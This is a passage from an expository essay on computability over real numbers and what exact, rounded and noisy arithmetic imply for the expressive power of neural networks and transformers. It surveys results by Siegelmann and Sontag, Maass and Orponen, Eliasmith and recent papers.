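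Every function that is computable in this sense is also continuous, which restricts how a machine can apply the categories in the previous section. A continuous function that assigns every point on a line to one of two categories must assign them all to the same one. With prototypes at 0 and 1, no machine can therefore apply the nearest-prototype rule at every point, because an item at or very near 0.5 may force it to read digits for ever. A machine can compute the graded rule, in which membership falls smoothly from one prototype to the other. It can also sort every item if either answer is acceptable between 0.49 and 0.51. The answer to question (b) therefore depends on the theory, because a machine in computable analysis can't apply a sharp category boundary everywhere in a continuous space, whereas a Blum-Shub-Smale machine can.

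### Computing with differential equations

The third theory idealizes a machine that people built. Lord Kelvin proposed in 1876 to solve differential equations by connecting mechanical integrators, devices that add up a changing quantity over time. Engineers took more than 50 years to overcome the mechanical problems, and Vannevar Bush's Differential Analyzer began operating at MIT in 1931. In 1941 Claude Shannon, who had worked on the machine, described an idealized version called the *general-purpose analog computer*. It is a circuit of units that supply constants, add, multiply and integrate. The value on each wire changes continuously, and the circuit generates a function if one wire carries that function's value at each moment.

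One integrator can compute the exponential function. If its output is fed back as its input, the output *y* grows at a rate equal to its own value, so *y*′ = *y*. Starting from 1, *y* reaches e, about 2.718, after one unit of time. Two integrators can produce the sine and cosine, using *y*′ = *z* and *z*′ = −*y*.

Shannon thought that the machine could generate exactly the functions that satisfy an algebraic differential equation, meaning a polynomial equation that connects time, the function and its rates of change. According to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (Bournez and Campagnolo, 2009), his proof had gaps that later authors partly repaired. A refined version of the machine generates exactly the functions that occur in solutions of *y*′ = *p*(*t*, *y*), where *y* is a list of values and *p* a list of polynomials. Shannon's machine can't generate the Gamma function, which extends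 factorials to numbers between the integers, because that function satisfies no algebraic differential equation. The machine also can't test whether *x* equals 0, because such a test requires a jump and all the functions it generates are smooth.

### How far the theories agree

Turing machines and the lambda calculus define the same computable functions, but theories of computation over the real numbers differ even on simple examples. The table uses each theory's own standard for computing a function.

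| Theory | Tests whether *x* = 0 | Computes e^*x* | Computes Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum-Shub-Smale machine | yes | no | no |
| Computable analysis | no | yes | yes |
| Shannon's machine, read at time *x* | no | yes | no |
| Shannon's machine, left to settle | no | yes | yes |

The last row comes from using the analog machine differently. An operator sets *x* as a starting value and lets the circuit run, instead of reading the output at time *x*. One wire then settles towards the answer while another carries a shrinking bound on the remaining error. Daniel Graça showed in 2004 that the machine can compute the Gamma function this way. In 2007 Graça, Bournez, Campagnolo and Emmanuel Hainry proved that, on a bounded interval, the machine then computes exactly the functions computable in computable analysis. So a theory about smoothly changing voltages or turning shafts describes the same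 set of functions as a theory about Turing machines reading digits.

In 2006, Bournez and Hainry found another link by building all the computable functions over the real numbers from a few basic functions, repeatedly applying operations such as solving linear differential equations and taking certain limits. The operations must be restricted, though. The physicist Cristopher Moore had proposed a similar theory in 1996 that included an operation for finding the smallest zero of any function, which produces functions no Turing machine can compute. As with Blum-Shub-Smale machines, the problem is the assumption that a machine can always recognize when a number is exactly 0.

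Such results made Bournez and Campagnolo hopeful that a unified theory of analog computation was not far off, though they thought nobody had made a significant effort to unify the concepts. The agreement among analog models is still narrower than the agreement among discrete models. It leaves out Blum-Shub-Smale machines, and it concerns which functions a machine can compute, while users of neural networks also care about the resources a computation takes.

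### What training costs with exact numbers and with bits

The choice of theory also changes how hard it is to train a network. One version of the training problem is to decide whether a network with a given architecture has any weights that keep its total error on a set of examples below a given limit. With real weights and exact arithmetic, this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for a network with a single hidden layer. Theorists believe that this is harder than any problem in NP. One reason is that a solution may involve numbers such as √2, which nobody can write out in full to be checked.

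Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, instead look for weights that are fractions with a limited number of bits. The difficulty of this problem depends on the activation function, which a unit applies to its weighted total. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. For deep networks with ReLU, the problem is NP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in NP but a proposed set of weights is easy to check. If the activation function is a polynomial such as *x*², the problem is #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem.

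Squaring has this effect because it roughly doubles the length of a number. After 100 layers of squaring, the number 3 grows to about 2 × 10³⁰ bits. A Blum-Shub-Smale machine can compute the result in 100 steps, but no physical computer could store it. ReLU never makes a number longer, so only multiplication by the weights adds length, and it adds a limited amount per layer. The same difference affects backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how each weight should change. With exact arithmetic and polynomial activations, an algorithm can easily determine whether the error rises or falls as a given weight increases. In the bit version, no efficient algorithm can do this in every case if two unproved conjectures hold.

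These results concern the worst case, and the #P-hardness proof uses an unusual measure of error that picks out one bit of a very long number. Doron-Arad and Mossel do not classify smooth activation functions such as tanh. They also show that one step of training becomes easy again if every activation function's output has a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware. Their paper therefore explains little about why engineers prefer ReLU, but it does show that counting each exact operation as one step can make a problem look either harder or easier than it is for a digital computer. Rounding can also change how many examples a learner needs. For one specially constructed task, a fixed number of examples is enough when numbers are exact, but when they are rounded to *q* bits, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to *q*.

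### One network for every continuous function

Like a Blum-Shub-Smale machine, a neural network with real activations computes step by step on exact real numbers. But if it uses ReLU and has no separate comparison step, its output is a continuous function of its input, like every computable function in computable analysis. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired precision, but each function and level of precision requires a new network.

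Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, prove that one network with fixed weights can approximate any function *f* whose description it is given. The network receives the input *x*, the description of *f*, and the permitted error ε. It repeatedly takes its own output as its next input, and after some number of repetitions its result is within ε of *f*(*x*) for every *x* in the region. The description of *f* is a real number whose digits encode successively better approximations. If a Turing machine can compute *f*, the number of repetitions grows only polynomially with the machine's running time.

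In the proof the network simulates a discrete machine, so it has to extract bits from real numbers. A continuous network can't do this by reading binary digits, because ½ + ε and ½ − ε have different first digits however small ε is. The proof instead uses a method that goes back to work from the 1990s, writing the bits in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. Codes that begin with 1 then lie between ⅓ and ½, and codes that begin with 3 lie between ⅚ and 1. The expression max(0, 3*y* − 1.5) − max(0, 3*y* − 2.5) gives 0 for every code *y* in the first range and 1 for every code in the second. It takes intermediate values only in the gap between the ranges, where there are no codes.

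A continuous network can thus apply an exact rule to discrete symbols if there are gaps between the symbols' codes, much as in Smolensky's picture of flags in a plane. Such codes are isolated in sense (c). The harder part of the proof concerns *x* itself, which can be any number in the region, with no gaps between its possible values.

### Networks as arithmetic circuits

Networks can also be compared with circuits of bounded depth that compute over the real numbers. An *arithmetic circuit* is laid out like a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, but its wires carry real numbers and its gates add or multiply them.

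Barlag, Strieker and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks and Arithmetic Circuits*, compare arithmetic circuits with graph neural networks, which process graphs such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. In each layer, every node updates its vector using those of its neighbours. Barlag and colleagues let each node use any arithmetic circuit of fixed depth for this update, provided that the order of the neighbours makes no difference. They prove that such networks, with a fixed number of layers, compute the same functions as arithmetic circuits of fixed depth whose size grows only polynomially with the input. The network's activation function, whether ReLU, tanh or another common choice, becomes an extra type of gate in the circuit.

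One direction of the proof expresses the network's layers as a circuit. In the other direction, the network takes the circuit as its input graph and evaluates it layer by layer. In the paper's example, three input nodes hold 6, 9 and 5. The node for an addition gate replaces its label with 6 + 9 = 15, and in the next layer the node for a multiplication gate computes 5 × 15 = 75.

Earlier papers had mostly compared graph networks with circuits or logical formulas that give yes-or-no answers. Barlag and colleagues object that this confuses what a network can compute with how well bits can approximate real numbers. Their theorem implies that enlarging a graph network without adding layers will not let it compute anything outside the class of circuits the theorem describes. But they acknowledge that little is known about which functions lie outside that class, so for now the theorem mostly restates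 the open question of what these networks cannot compute as a question about circuits.

They suggested studying transformers in the same way, and one of them did so with a colleague in May 2026. In *Average Attention Transformers and Arithmetic Circuits*, Ehrmuth and Strieker (2026) consider a simplified form of attention, the operation by which each position in a transformer collects information from other positions. An ordinary transformer scores every pair of positions and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score. For the scores 2, 5, 5 and 1, the weights are about 0.02, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.01. *Average attention* instead divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score, giving 0, ½, ½ and 0.

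If one of the 5s falls to 4.999, the softmax weights hardly change, but average attention moves all the weight to the other 5. No circuit of addition and multiplication gates can reproduce this jump, because such circuits compute polynomials, which are continuous. Ehrmuth and Strieker therefore add sign gates, which output 1 for positive numbers, 0 for zero and −1 for negative numbers. They prove that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size with these gates can compute everything an average-attention transformer computes. Conversely, a single transformer can simulate all the circuits in one such family. As with graph networks, it has to receive the circuit as part of its input, and it uses arithmetic circuits instead of the small networks that normally process each position.

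A sign gate makes an exact comparison, which Blum-Shub-Smale machines can do but which is not computable in computable analysis. Softmax uses the exponential function, which Blum-Shub-Smale machines lack. Idealized transformers with sign gates therefore differ from those with softmax in the same way the two theories differ, and a theorem about one kind may not hold for the other.

### What a transformer with exact numbers can express

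Until recently, theorists could prove limits on transformers only by restricting the precision, the number of layers or the form of attention, or by assuming an unproved conjecture. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves limits for softmax transformers with any fixed number of layers and exact real numbers. The transformer accepts an input if its final output is greater than 0, so it combines softmax's exact exponential function with an exact comparison, a combination that neither Blum-Shub-Smale machines nor computable analysis allows.

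The proof uses the *VC dimension* (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which measures how many distinctions a network can make. A family of yes-or-no rules *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs yes or no, some rule in the family produces that labelling. The family's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. The rules "*x* is greater than θ", one for each real number θ, have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label any single point yes or no but can't label the smaller of two points yes and the larger no. The rules "sin(θ*x*) is greater than 0" also have only one real parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite because the sine wave can oscillate arbitrarily fast.

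For a transformer, the family consists of all the rules that one architecture can produce with different weights. Dooley and colleagues prove that for inputs of length *n* its VC dimension is at most a constant times *n*⁴. The idea is to count regions in the space of possible weights. Two sets of weights that label the chosen inputs differently must lie in different regions, and shattering *V* inputs requires all 2^*V* labellings. If there are few regions, *V* must be small. The proof runs roughly as follows:

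1. Replace each ReLU with two cases, one where it outputs 0 and one where it passes its input on. Each combination of cases gives a smooth function. The number of combinations is exponential in *n*, but only its logarithm counts in the end.
2. Remove the divisions and square roots by adding new variables. An attention weight *z*, for example, becomes a variable that satisfies the equation *z* × (the sum of e^*s* over all the scores *s*) = e^(its own score).
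3. Count the exponentials. Each pair of positions has a score, so their number *q* grows in proportion to *n*².
4. Apply a theorem by Askold Khovanskii, which limits the number of separate pieces in the solution set of such equations. The logarithm of this number grows at most like *q*², and therefore like *n*⁴.
5. Apply a theorem that Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre published in 1997, which turns the limit on the number of pieces into a limit on the VC dimension.

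The exponent is 4 because attention compares pairs of positions and Khovanskii's theorem squares the number of exponentials. It may be higher than necessary, since the VC dimension of the best known example grows only in proportion to *n*.

### A function out of reach and an uncomputable one within reach

The bound implies that transformers cannot express some *symmetric* functions, which depend only on how often each symbol occurs in a string and not on the order of the symbols. With six symbols, a string of length *n* has (*n*+1)(*n*+2)(*n*+3)(*n*+4)(*n*+5)/120 possible combinations of counts, which is 96,560,646 for *n* = 100. Take one string for each combination. Every way of labelling these strings corresponds to a symmetric function, so the family of all symmetric functions shatters them, and its VC dimension is at least this number. The number grows like *n*⁵, which eventually exceeds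 any constant times *n*⁴. For long enough inputs, there is therefore some symmetric function that the transformer cannot express with any weights, even if the weights change with the length of the input.

If the bound were exactly *n*⁴, this would happen from *n* = 105 onwards. The real bound includes a constant that depends on the transformer's size, so the necessary length could be far greater for a large model. The argument doesn't identify any particular function that a transformer can't compute, and the functions whose existence it proves may not be computable by any algorithm. With five symbols, the count grows only like *n*⁴, so the argument no longer works. For two symbols, Dooley and colleagues construct a transformer that can compute every symmetric function, provided the vectors marking each position may differ from function to function.

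Exact weights also let transformers do something no computer can. Let Ω be the probability that a certain universal Turing machine halts when its program consists of random coin flips. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin introduced this number, and no algorithm can compute its digits. No algorithm can recognize the strings of 0s and 1s in which the proportion of 1s is less than Ω either, because one that did could find Ω to any precision by testing strings with different proportions. A one-layer transformer can recognize them, with Ω as one of its weights. Its attention averages equally over all positions to get the proportion *x* of 1s, and the next step computes max(0, Ω − *x*). The transformer accepts the string if the result is greater than 0.

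One of the transformer's weights is the number Ω, so the uncomputable information is built in, as it is in the Blum-Shub-Smale machine with a special constant. No training procedure that runs on a computer could find this weight exactly. The example is therefore a reason to distrust models with arbitrary real weights, not evidence that neural networks can compute more than Turing machines can.

### How much a transformer can read from one number

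If a weight can hold infinitely many digits, an activation might too, and a network could in principle store a whole book in one number. Dooley and colleagues show that a transformer could make little use of this capacity. Suppose the first position contains a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the task is to output its *b*th binary digit. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, this digit alternates between 0 and 1 across 2^*b* equal intervals. The third digit, for example, has eight intervals and is 1 in four of them. A transformer that reads the *b*th digit must therefore accept 2^(*b*−1) separate ranges of *x*. An argument similar to the one above shows that the logarithm of the number of ranges it can accept is at most a constant times *n*⁴. If *b* grows faster than *n*⁴, the transformer fails on all sufficiently long inputs.

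A Blum-Shub-Smale machine has no such limit because it can repeat the doubling step as often as needed, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The VC bound also rules out a 2022 construction that encoded an entire input string in a single fraction and was meant to let a transformer with average attention recognize any set of strings. The family of all sets of *n*-bit strings has a VC dimension of 2^*n*, far above *n*⁴.

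Transformers are much better at retrieving information from separate positions than from the digits of a single number. For example, if the input is a list of bits followed by a number *k*, one layer is enough to output the *k*th bit. The last position gives position *j* the score 4*kj* − 2*j*², which for *k* = 3 and the first five positions is 10, 16, 18, 16 and 10. The third position has the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by a constant makes its lead as large as necessary. It is therefore better for a transformer to keep separate items in separate vectors than in successive digits of the same number. This somewhat supports describing what it holds as a set of distinct items, though each item could still be continuous.

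The theorems apply only to the operations that Dooley and colleagues allow, which exclude rounding, and actual hardware rounds constantly. They reply that engineers routinely reduce the precision of a trained model without ruining its accuracy, so transformers in practice can't be relying on rounding to read low-order digits. This is good evidence about the models that training produces, but it doesn't rule out designing a transformer that exploits rounding.

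The bound is also of little use for understanding learning in practice. Dooley and colleagues use it to derive a limit of roughly *n*²/√*N* on how much worse a transformer can do on new inputs than on its *N* training examples. If we ignore constants and logarithms, bringing this limit down to 0.1 for inputs of *n* = 1,000 tokens would take about 100 trillion examples.

### What the theories leave out

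Theories of computation over the real numbers do exist, but Jaeger's narrower complaint is fair. A theorem about Turing machines holds for every equivalent model, whereas a theorem about real-valued networks may depend on whether the network compares numbers exactly, which functions it can apply in one step, and whether its weights have to be computable. Anyone applying such a theorem to a trained network has to check each of these assumptions.

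A second gap matters more for concepts, because computable analysis gives a precise account of approximation but not of similarity. In approximation, a machine approaches one correct value as closely as required. But the vector for "robin" is not an inaccurate version of the vector for "bird". The distance between them carries information about how the concepts are related, so a more precise calculation should not remove it. Continuity ensures only that sufficiently small changes in the input have small effects on the output. It doesn't determine how much of what a network learns about robins should apply to penguins, whose vector is some distance away.

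VC dimension does not take similarity into account. A rule that groups robins with submarines and sparrows with teapots counts as much as one that separates birds from machines. Arithmetic circuits specify how values combine, since each gate adds or multiplies particular inputs, but the theory treats those inputs only as quantities. One can prove that a circuit of a certain depth computes a certain function of the vectors for "pet" and "fish", but the proof does not show whether that function describes a goldfish or an animal that is half warm and half furry.

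## What limited precision and noise do to a real-valued network

No physical network computes with exact real numbers. A chip stores every activation in a fixed number of bits, and a neuron adds random errors to the signals it passes on. Either limit can reduce a network that could in theory compute anything to a machine with finitely many states. The theorems behind this reduction concern what a network can compute on ever longer inputs. They imply little about how its concepts are arranged, so they don't show that the network must represent those concepts discretely.

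### From integer to real weights

In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag worked out what recurrent networks could compute if every calculation were exact. Their networks have a fixed number of units and read one symbol at a time. Each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative and 1 if it exceeds 1. What such a network can compute depends on which numbers are allowed as weights.

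| Weights | Activations | What the network can recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | 0 or 1 | the regular languages, like a finite automaton |
| Fractions | fractions, with more and more digits | whatever a Turing machine can |
| Any real numbers | any numbers from 0 to 1 | every set of strings, given exponential time |

*On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved the result for fractions and found that about 1,000 units are enough for a universal machine. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (Šíma, 2021) reports that three units with fractional activations are enough for any Turing machine if all the others are on-off units. A network with two such units can recognize the strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, but a network with only one cannot do even that.

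A real-valued network can recognize strings of 0s followed by an equal number of 1s by storing the count in the size of a single number. One unit starts at 1 and halves its value at every 0. When the 1s begin, a second unit takes over this value and doubles it at every 1. After three 0s the value is 1/8, and three 1s bring it back to 1. On-off units check the order of the symbols and reject the string if another 1 follows. Longer strings require more digits. After 50 zeros the value is about 10⁻¹⁵, and an error of that size ruins the count.

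A network can store the whole tape of a Turing machine in the digits of a few activations. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that anyone who tried this would quickly run into hardware limits.

Real weights give a network information before the computation starts. *Analog computation Via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1993) describes a network with one weight whose digits encode an infinite list of circuits, one for each input length. The weight is written in base 9, where the digits 0, 2, 4 and 6 describe the gates and their connections, and an 8 marks the start of each circuit. The code skips the odd digits to leave gaps between the possible values, like the base-4 code in the previous section. For an input of *n* bits, the network finds the *n*th circuit in the list, copies out its digits and simulates it.

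Every yes-or-no function on strings of *n* bits has a circuit, so a suitable weight exists for every set of strings, including sets that no Turing machine can recognize. Some of these circuits are exponentially large, so the network may need exponential time. In polynomial time it can recognize the sets in the class P/poly, whose circuits grow only polynomially. The weight contains the answers, as with Ω in the previous section. Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) attribute the difference in power to Turing machines and networks with fractional weights both being finite. According to Šíma, an infinite series of classes lies between networks with fractional weights and networks with real weights, ordered by how much information the digits of the weights contain.

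Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that a computation of *T* steps depends only on the first digits of each weight, and the number of digits needed grows in proportion to *T*. An error can grow by at most a constant factor per step, so an error in a late enough digit has no effect before the computation ends. For any fixed running time, fractional weights would therefore do just as well as real ones, which add power only when inputs can be arbitrarily long.

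Fixed precision removes both kinds of extra power. Weiss (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, notes that the equivalence with Turing machines relies on infinite precision and unlimited time, and that without them the simplest type of recurrent network becomes a finite-state machine. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), a recurrent network with *D* units that stores *k* bits for each is a finite automaton with 2^(*kD*) states.

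### Precision and circuits

Theorists usually compare transformers with circuits of fixed depth instead. The August 2026 overview by Kolaitis and Sengupta relates a transformer's precision to two classes of these circuits, AC⁰ and TC⁰. In both classes, circuit size grows polynomially with the input, and gates can take any number of inputs. AC⁰ circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ circuits also have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. This lets TC⁰ circuits determine both whether most of the input bits are 1 and whether the number of 1s is even, neither of which AC⁰ circuits can do.

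Transformers with fixed precision recognize only languages in AC⁰. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length *n*, the limit is TC⁰. Logarithmic growth matters because attention often has to average over all *n* positions, which gives each a weight of 1/*n*. With 10 bits after the binary point, the smallest positive number is 1/1,024, so 1/*n* rounds to 0 once *n* exceeds 2,048. Each additional bit doubles the length the transformer can handle, and about 20 bits are enough for a million positions. Both limits are essentially tight, because transformers can compute everything in the corresponding class if the number of units may grow polynomially with *n*. The TC⁰ limit is hard to interpret, however, because nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC⁰.

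Transformers can compute more when they write out intermediate steps. With logarithmic precision and polynomially many steps, transformers with average attention recognize exactly the languages in P, and with unlimited steps transformers can simulate any Turing machine. To do this, the model writes down what the machine does at each step. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the past movements to get the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. These transformers keep the tape in a list of discrete tokens, rather than in the digits of a number as Siegelmann and Sontag's networks do, and need only enough precision to locate entries in the list.

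Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, determine exactly which languages one idealized type of fixed-precision transformer can recognize. These transformers use softmax attention, and each position can attend only to earlier ones and has no label giving its place in the sequence. They recognize the same languages as finite automata that never return to a state they have left. For example, they can recognize strings that contain an *a*, because an automaton that checks for this moves only once, from "not yet" to "found". They cannot recognize strings with an even number of 1s, because the automaton that checks for this goes back and forth between its two states. They also cannot recognize brackets nested to a limited depth, although a finite automaton can.

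The proof has to deal with the vanishing weights. Suppose a transformer must decide at each position whether an *a* has occurred earlier, and precision is so low that attention works only if it selects a single position. If it spreads over two, both weights round to 0. Li and Cotterell solve the problem with a second layer:

| | a | b | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer: is there an earlier *a*? | no | yes | yes | no | no |
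| Mark each *a* for which the first layer gives "yes" | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Second layer: is there an earlier mark? | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| "Yes" from either layer | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first layer fails at the fourth and fifth positions, where there are two earlier *a*s. But only one *a* gets a mark, so the second layer can find it. This works because the task needs only a yes-or-no answer. An exact count would eventually grow too large for a fixed number of bits.

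Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on a range of languages and tested them on longer strings. The models were 100% accurate on every language that they can handle according to the theory. They always made errors on the others, whatever the learning rate or random starting weights. The agreement is unusually good for a theorem about idealized networks, though practical language models, unlike these networks, have position labels.

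Rounding can also let a network compute functions that it could not compute with exact arithmetic. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) notes that with rounded numbers, the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000, because the machine rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 after each addition, but 4 + 4 + 1,000 gives 1,010. With exact arithmetic, a transformer without masking or position labels cannot use word order, so it cannot distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, prove that rounding lets such a transformer represent some functions that depend on order.

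Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Every Bit Counts*, prove that for every number *p*, there is a task that a one-layer transformer can do with *p* bits of precision but not with *p* − 1, regardless of training. The task is to check whether two strings, encoded in a specially chosen way, are identical. The proof does not cover models with more layers.

Rounding also removes some obstacles to training. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, show that no algorithm can recover every real-valued network exactly from examples of its behaviour, but that this problem disappears once all the numbers are rounded to a grid. However, no algorithm can correctly round every real number, for the same reason that none can apply the nearest-prototype rule at every point.

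### Why a noisy machine has finitely many states

Noise differs from limited precision in that an activation can still take any value, but nobody can control exactly which one. In 1963 Michael Rabin studied automata with partly random transitions and proved that they recognize only regular languages if they keep a margin between accepting and rejecting. Maass and Orponen extended this result to analog machines in the 1990s in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann (2018) give a general version in *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, whose core argument takes only a few lines.

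After reading a string *u*, a noisy machine could be in many different states. Let P_*u* be the probability distribution over them. Suppose the machine must end in an accepting state with a probability of at least 90% for strings in the language, and at most 10% for all others. The difference of 0.8 is the acceptance gap. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of states. The proof is as follows:

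1. Take two strings *u* and *v* whose distributions P_*u* and P_*v* are less than 0.8 apart.
2. Let the machine read the same further string *w* after each. The same transitions and the same kind of noise act on both distributions, and no such process can increase the distance between them. They are still less than 0.8 apart.
3. The machine therefore can't accept *uw* and reject *vw*, because that would require a distance of at least 0.8. Since this holds for every *w*, the machine must treat *u* and *v* alike from then on.
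4. Suppose that finitely many groups, each less than 0.8 across, cover all the distributions the machine can reach. Then there are only finitely many kinds of string that it can treat differently.
5. A finite automaton with one state for each kind recognizes the same language, so the language is regular.

The noise comes in at step 4. If a state is a point on a line of length 1 and the noise spreads it evenly over a stretch of length 0.2, then the values 0.50 and 0.51 give distributions that overlap by 95%. For two such distributions to be 0.8 apart, their centres must be at least 0.16 apart, so only a few fit on the line.

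Ben-Hur and colleagues state a sufficient condition. The input alphabet must be finite, and there must be a constant *K* and a fixed probability distribution μ such that, from any state and for any input symbol, the probability of landing in a region is at most *K* times its probability under μ. In the example, *K* is 5 and μ is spread evenly over the line. To meet this condition, the noise must blur the whole state. If a single unit were free of noise, the condition could fail, and that unit could keep storing information in its digits. Maass and Orponen use a slightly different condition, which requires the noise density to vary smoothly except across a finite number of boundaries.

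Limiting activations to a bounded range does not by itself limit them to finitely many separate regions. Maass and Orponen found that an earlier proof by Mike Casey wrongly assumed it does. For example, the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on are all separate, and infinitely many of them fit between 0 and 1.

The theorem applies however weak the noise is, however long the machine runs, and whatever its real-valued weights are. Larger errors do not always destroy more information. In Maass and Orponen's example, noise that moves every activation *x* very close to −*x* produces large errors but preserves most of the information, while noise that scatters *x* moderately widely around its original value destroys more. They also show that noise puts a finite limit on the VC dimension of a network without loops, and that this limit does not depend on the size of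 the network beyond its first hidden layer.

### Why rounding only delays forgetting

A noisy network can recognize only regular languages, and whether it can recognize all of them depends on how large the errors can get. Maass and Orponen proved that for every regular language, there is a network that recognizes it perfectly as long as no error exceeds some level, because rounding never fails when the errors are that small.

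Gaussian noise has no maximum, so large errors do occur, though rarely. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that under Gaussian and similar noise, there is some number *r* such that only the last *r* symbols of a long string can affect the answer. A recurrent network with such noise can therefore recognize the strings that end with 0 but not those that begin with 0, which even a tiny automaton can recognize.

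Their proof starts from the fact that this kind of noise can move the network from any state to anywhere in some fixed region. One can therefore treat each step as having a small probability *c* of sending the network to a state drawn from a fixed distribution, regardless of its previous state. Such a jump erases everything the network had stored. The chance of getting through *r* steps without a jump is at most (1 − *c*)^*r*. Once this is smaller than the acceptance gap, nothing from before those *r* steps can change the answer. With *c* at 1% and a gap of 0.8, this takes 23 steps.

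For a network that rounds well, *c* can be extremely small. Suppose a unit stores a 0 or a 1 and rounds to the nearer of the two after each step. It flips if an error toward the other value exceeds 0.5. The table shows how long its value stays at least 90% reliable, compared with a unit that lets errors accumulate and rounds only when it is read.

| Noise per step (standard deviation) | Chance of a flip per step | Reliable steps without rounding | Reliable steps with rounding |
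|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.6% | 3 | 17 |
| 0.10 | 0.00003% | 15 | about 390,000 |
| 0.05 | about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 60 | about 1.5 × 10²² |

At a billion steps per second, the unit in the last row would remain reliable for more than 400,000 years. Rounding only delays forgetting, but the delay can be so long that the theorem makes no practical difference.

The theorem also applies only to networks with loops. Maass and Sontag show how to protect a network without loops from the same noise by multiplying all its weights by a large factor, which makes the noise small relative to the signals. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and can read the first token of its input again each time it produces a new token, so it can check whether a string begins with 0 without carrying that information from one step to the next.

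### Many states, and a gap the theorem assumes

A finite number of states can still be enormous. If each of 1,000 units has just two levels that the network can reliably tell apart, the network has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹, and could keep track of brackets nested about that deep. The set of all properly matched brackets is not regular, but nobody will ever write a text nested deeply enough to exceed that limit. Practical models also have a maximum input length (Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example), and every finite set of strings is regular. We therefore learn almost nothing about how a network works from knowing that it is equivalent to some finite automaton. A description in terms of 1,000 units and their weights might be a useful explanation, but an automaton with 10³⁰¹ unrelated states would not be.

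The noise theorem assumes that a machine gives a clear yes or no to every string. It implies that if the machine treats two strings differently, their distributions must be at least as far apart as the acceptance gap. The resulting empty space between the groups seems to provide some evidence that concepts are isolated, but it comes from the assumption. Because the theorem assumes a sharp boundary, which concerns question (b) at the start, it can't serve as independent evidence about question (c).

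Many networks do not have to meet this requirement. Suppose a network stores a colour's shade as a number between 0 and 1, with the noise from the earlier example. A single reading cannot distinguish a shade of 0.50 from one of 0.51, but the average of about 500 readings usually can. The two states still mean slightly different things, and so do all the states in between. Noise therefore makes a continuous family of concepts harder to read without dividing it into separate concepts.

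### Eliasmith's argument from neural noise

The same distinction matters for brains. In the 1990s, Timothy van Gelder and other cognitive scientists argued that the mind is a dynamical system, best described by equations for continuous change, and that it does not compute with symbols or other representations. They relied heavily on the claim that thought, like the movement of an arm, is continuous in time.

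Eliasmith (2001), in *Attractive and In-Discrete*, replies that every physical system is continuous in this sense, including a digital computer, so continuity cannot be what makes minds special. Neurons are also too noisy to exploit it. If the exact time between two spikes mattered, a neuron would transmit an infinite amount of information. But synapses often fail to release their chemical transmitter, the amount they release varies, and nerve fibres shift the timing of spikes. Researchers have measured about 3 to 7 bits of information per spike, enough to distinguish 8 to 128 possibilities. Eliasmith concludes that continuity is irrelevant to understanding cognition, and that one can describe the brain equally well as continuous and noisy or as discrete.

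Eliasmith also sees a tension in the dynamical view, whose supporters often identify concepts with attractors. This makes concepts discrete, because a state cannot lie partly in one attractor's basin and partly in another's.

The argument from noise is convincing against anyone who thinks the brain gains power from unlimited precision, as Siegelmann and Sontag's networks do, but it is weaker as an argument about concepts. A reader of Piccinini's blog post *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* accepted that noise makes a discrete description of any physical system possible, but added that this description only approximates a continuous, noisy system. Neighbouring levels in a 128-level code can also still count as similar, as they do in the 256-level pixels in the first section. Eliasmith's figures therefore bear mainly on whether a state can take only separate values (question a). They do not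 settle question (c), or whether operations depend only on a symbol's identity (question d). If both descriptions are equally good, noise also gives no reason to prefer the discrete one.

### How few bits trained networks need

Engineers reduce the precision of artificial networks to save memory and time, a practice called quantization. In the simplest method, they rescale the numbers and round them to integers, from −127 to 127 for 8 bits or from −7 to 7 for 4 bits. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that 8 and 4 bits are common for transformers, that current chips have special circuits for such formats, and that some researchers have gone as low as one bit.

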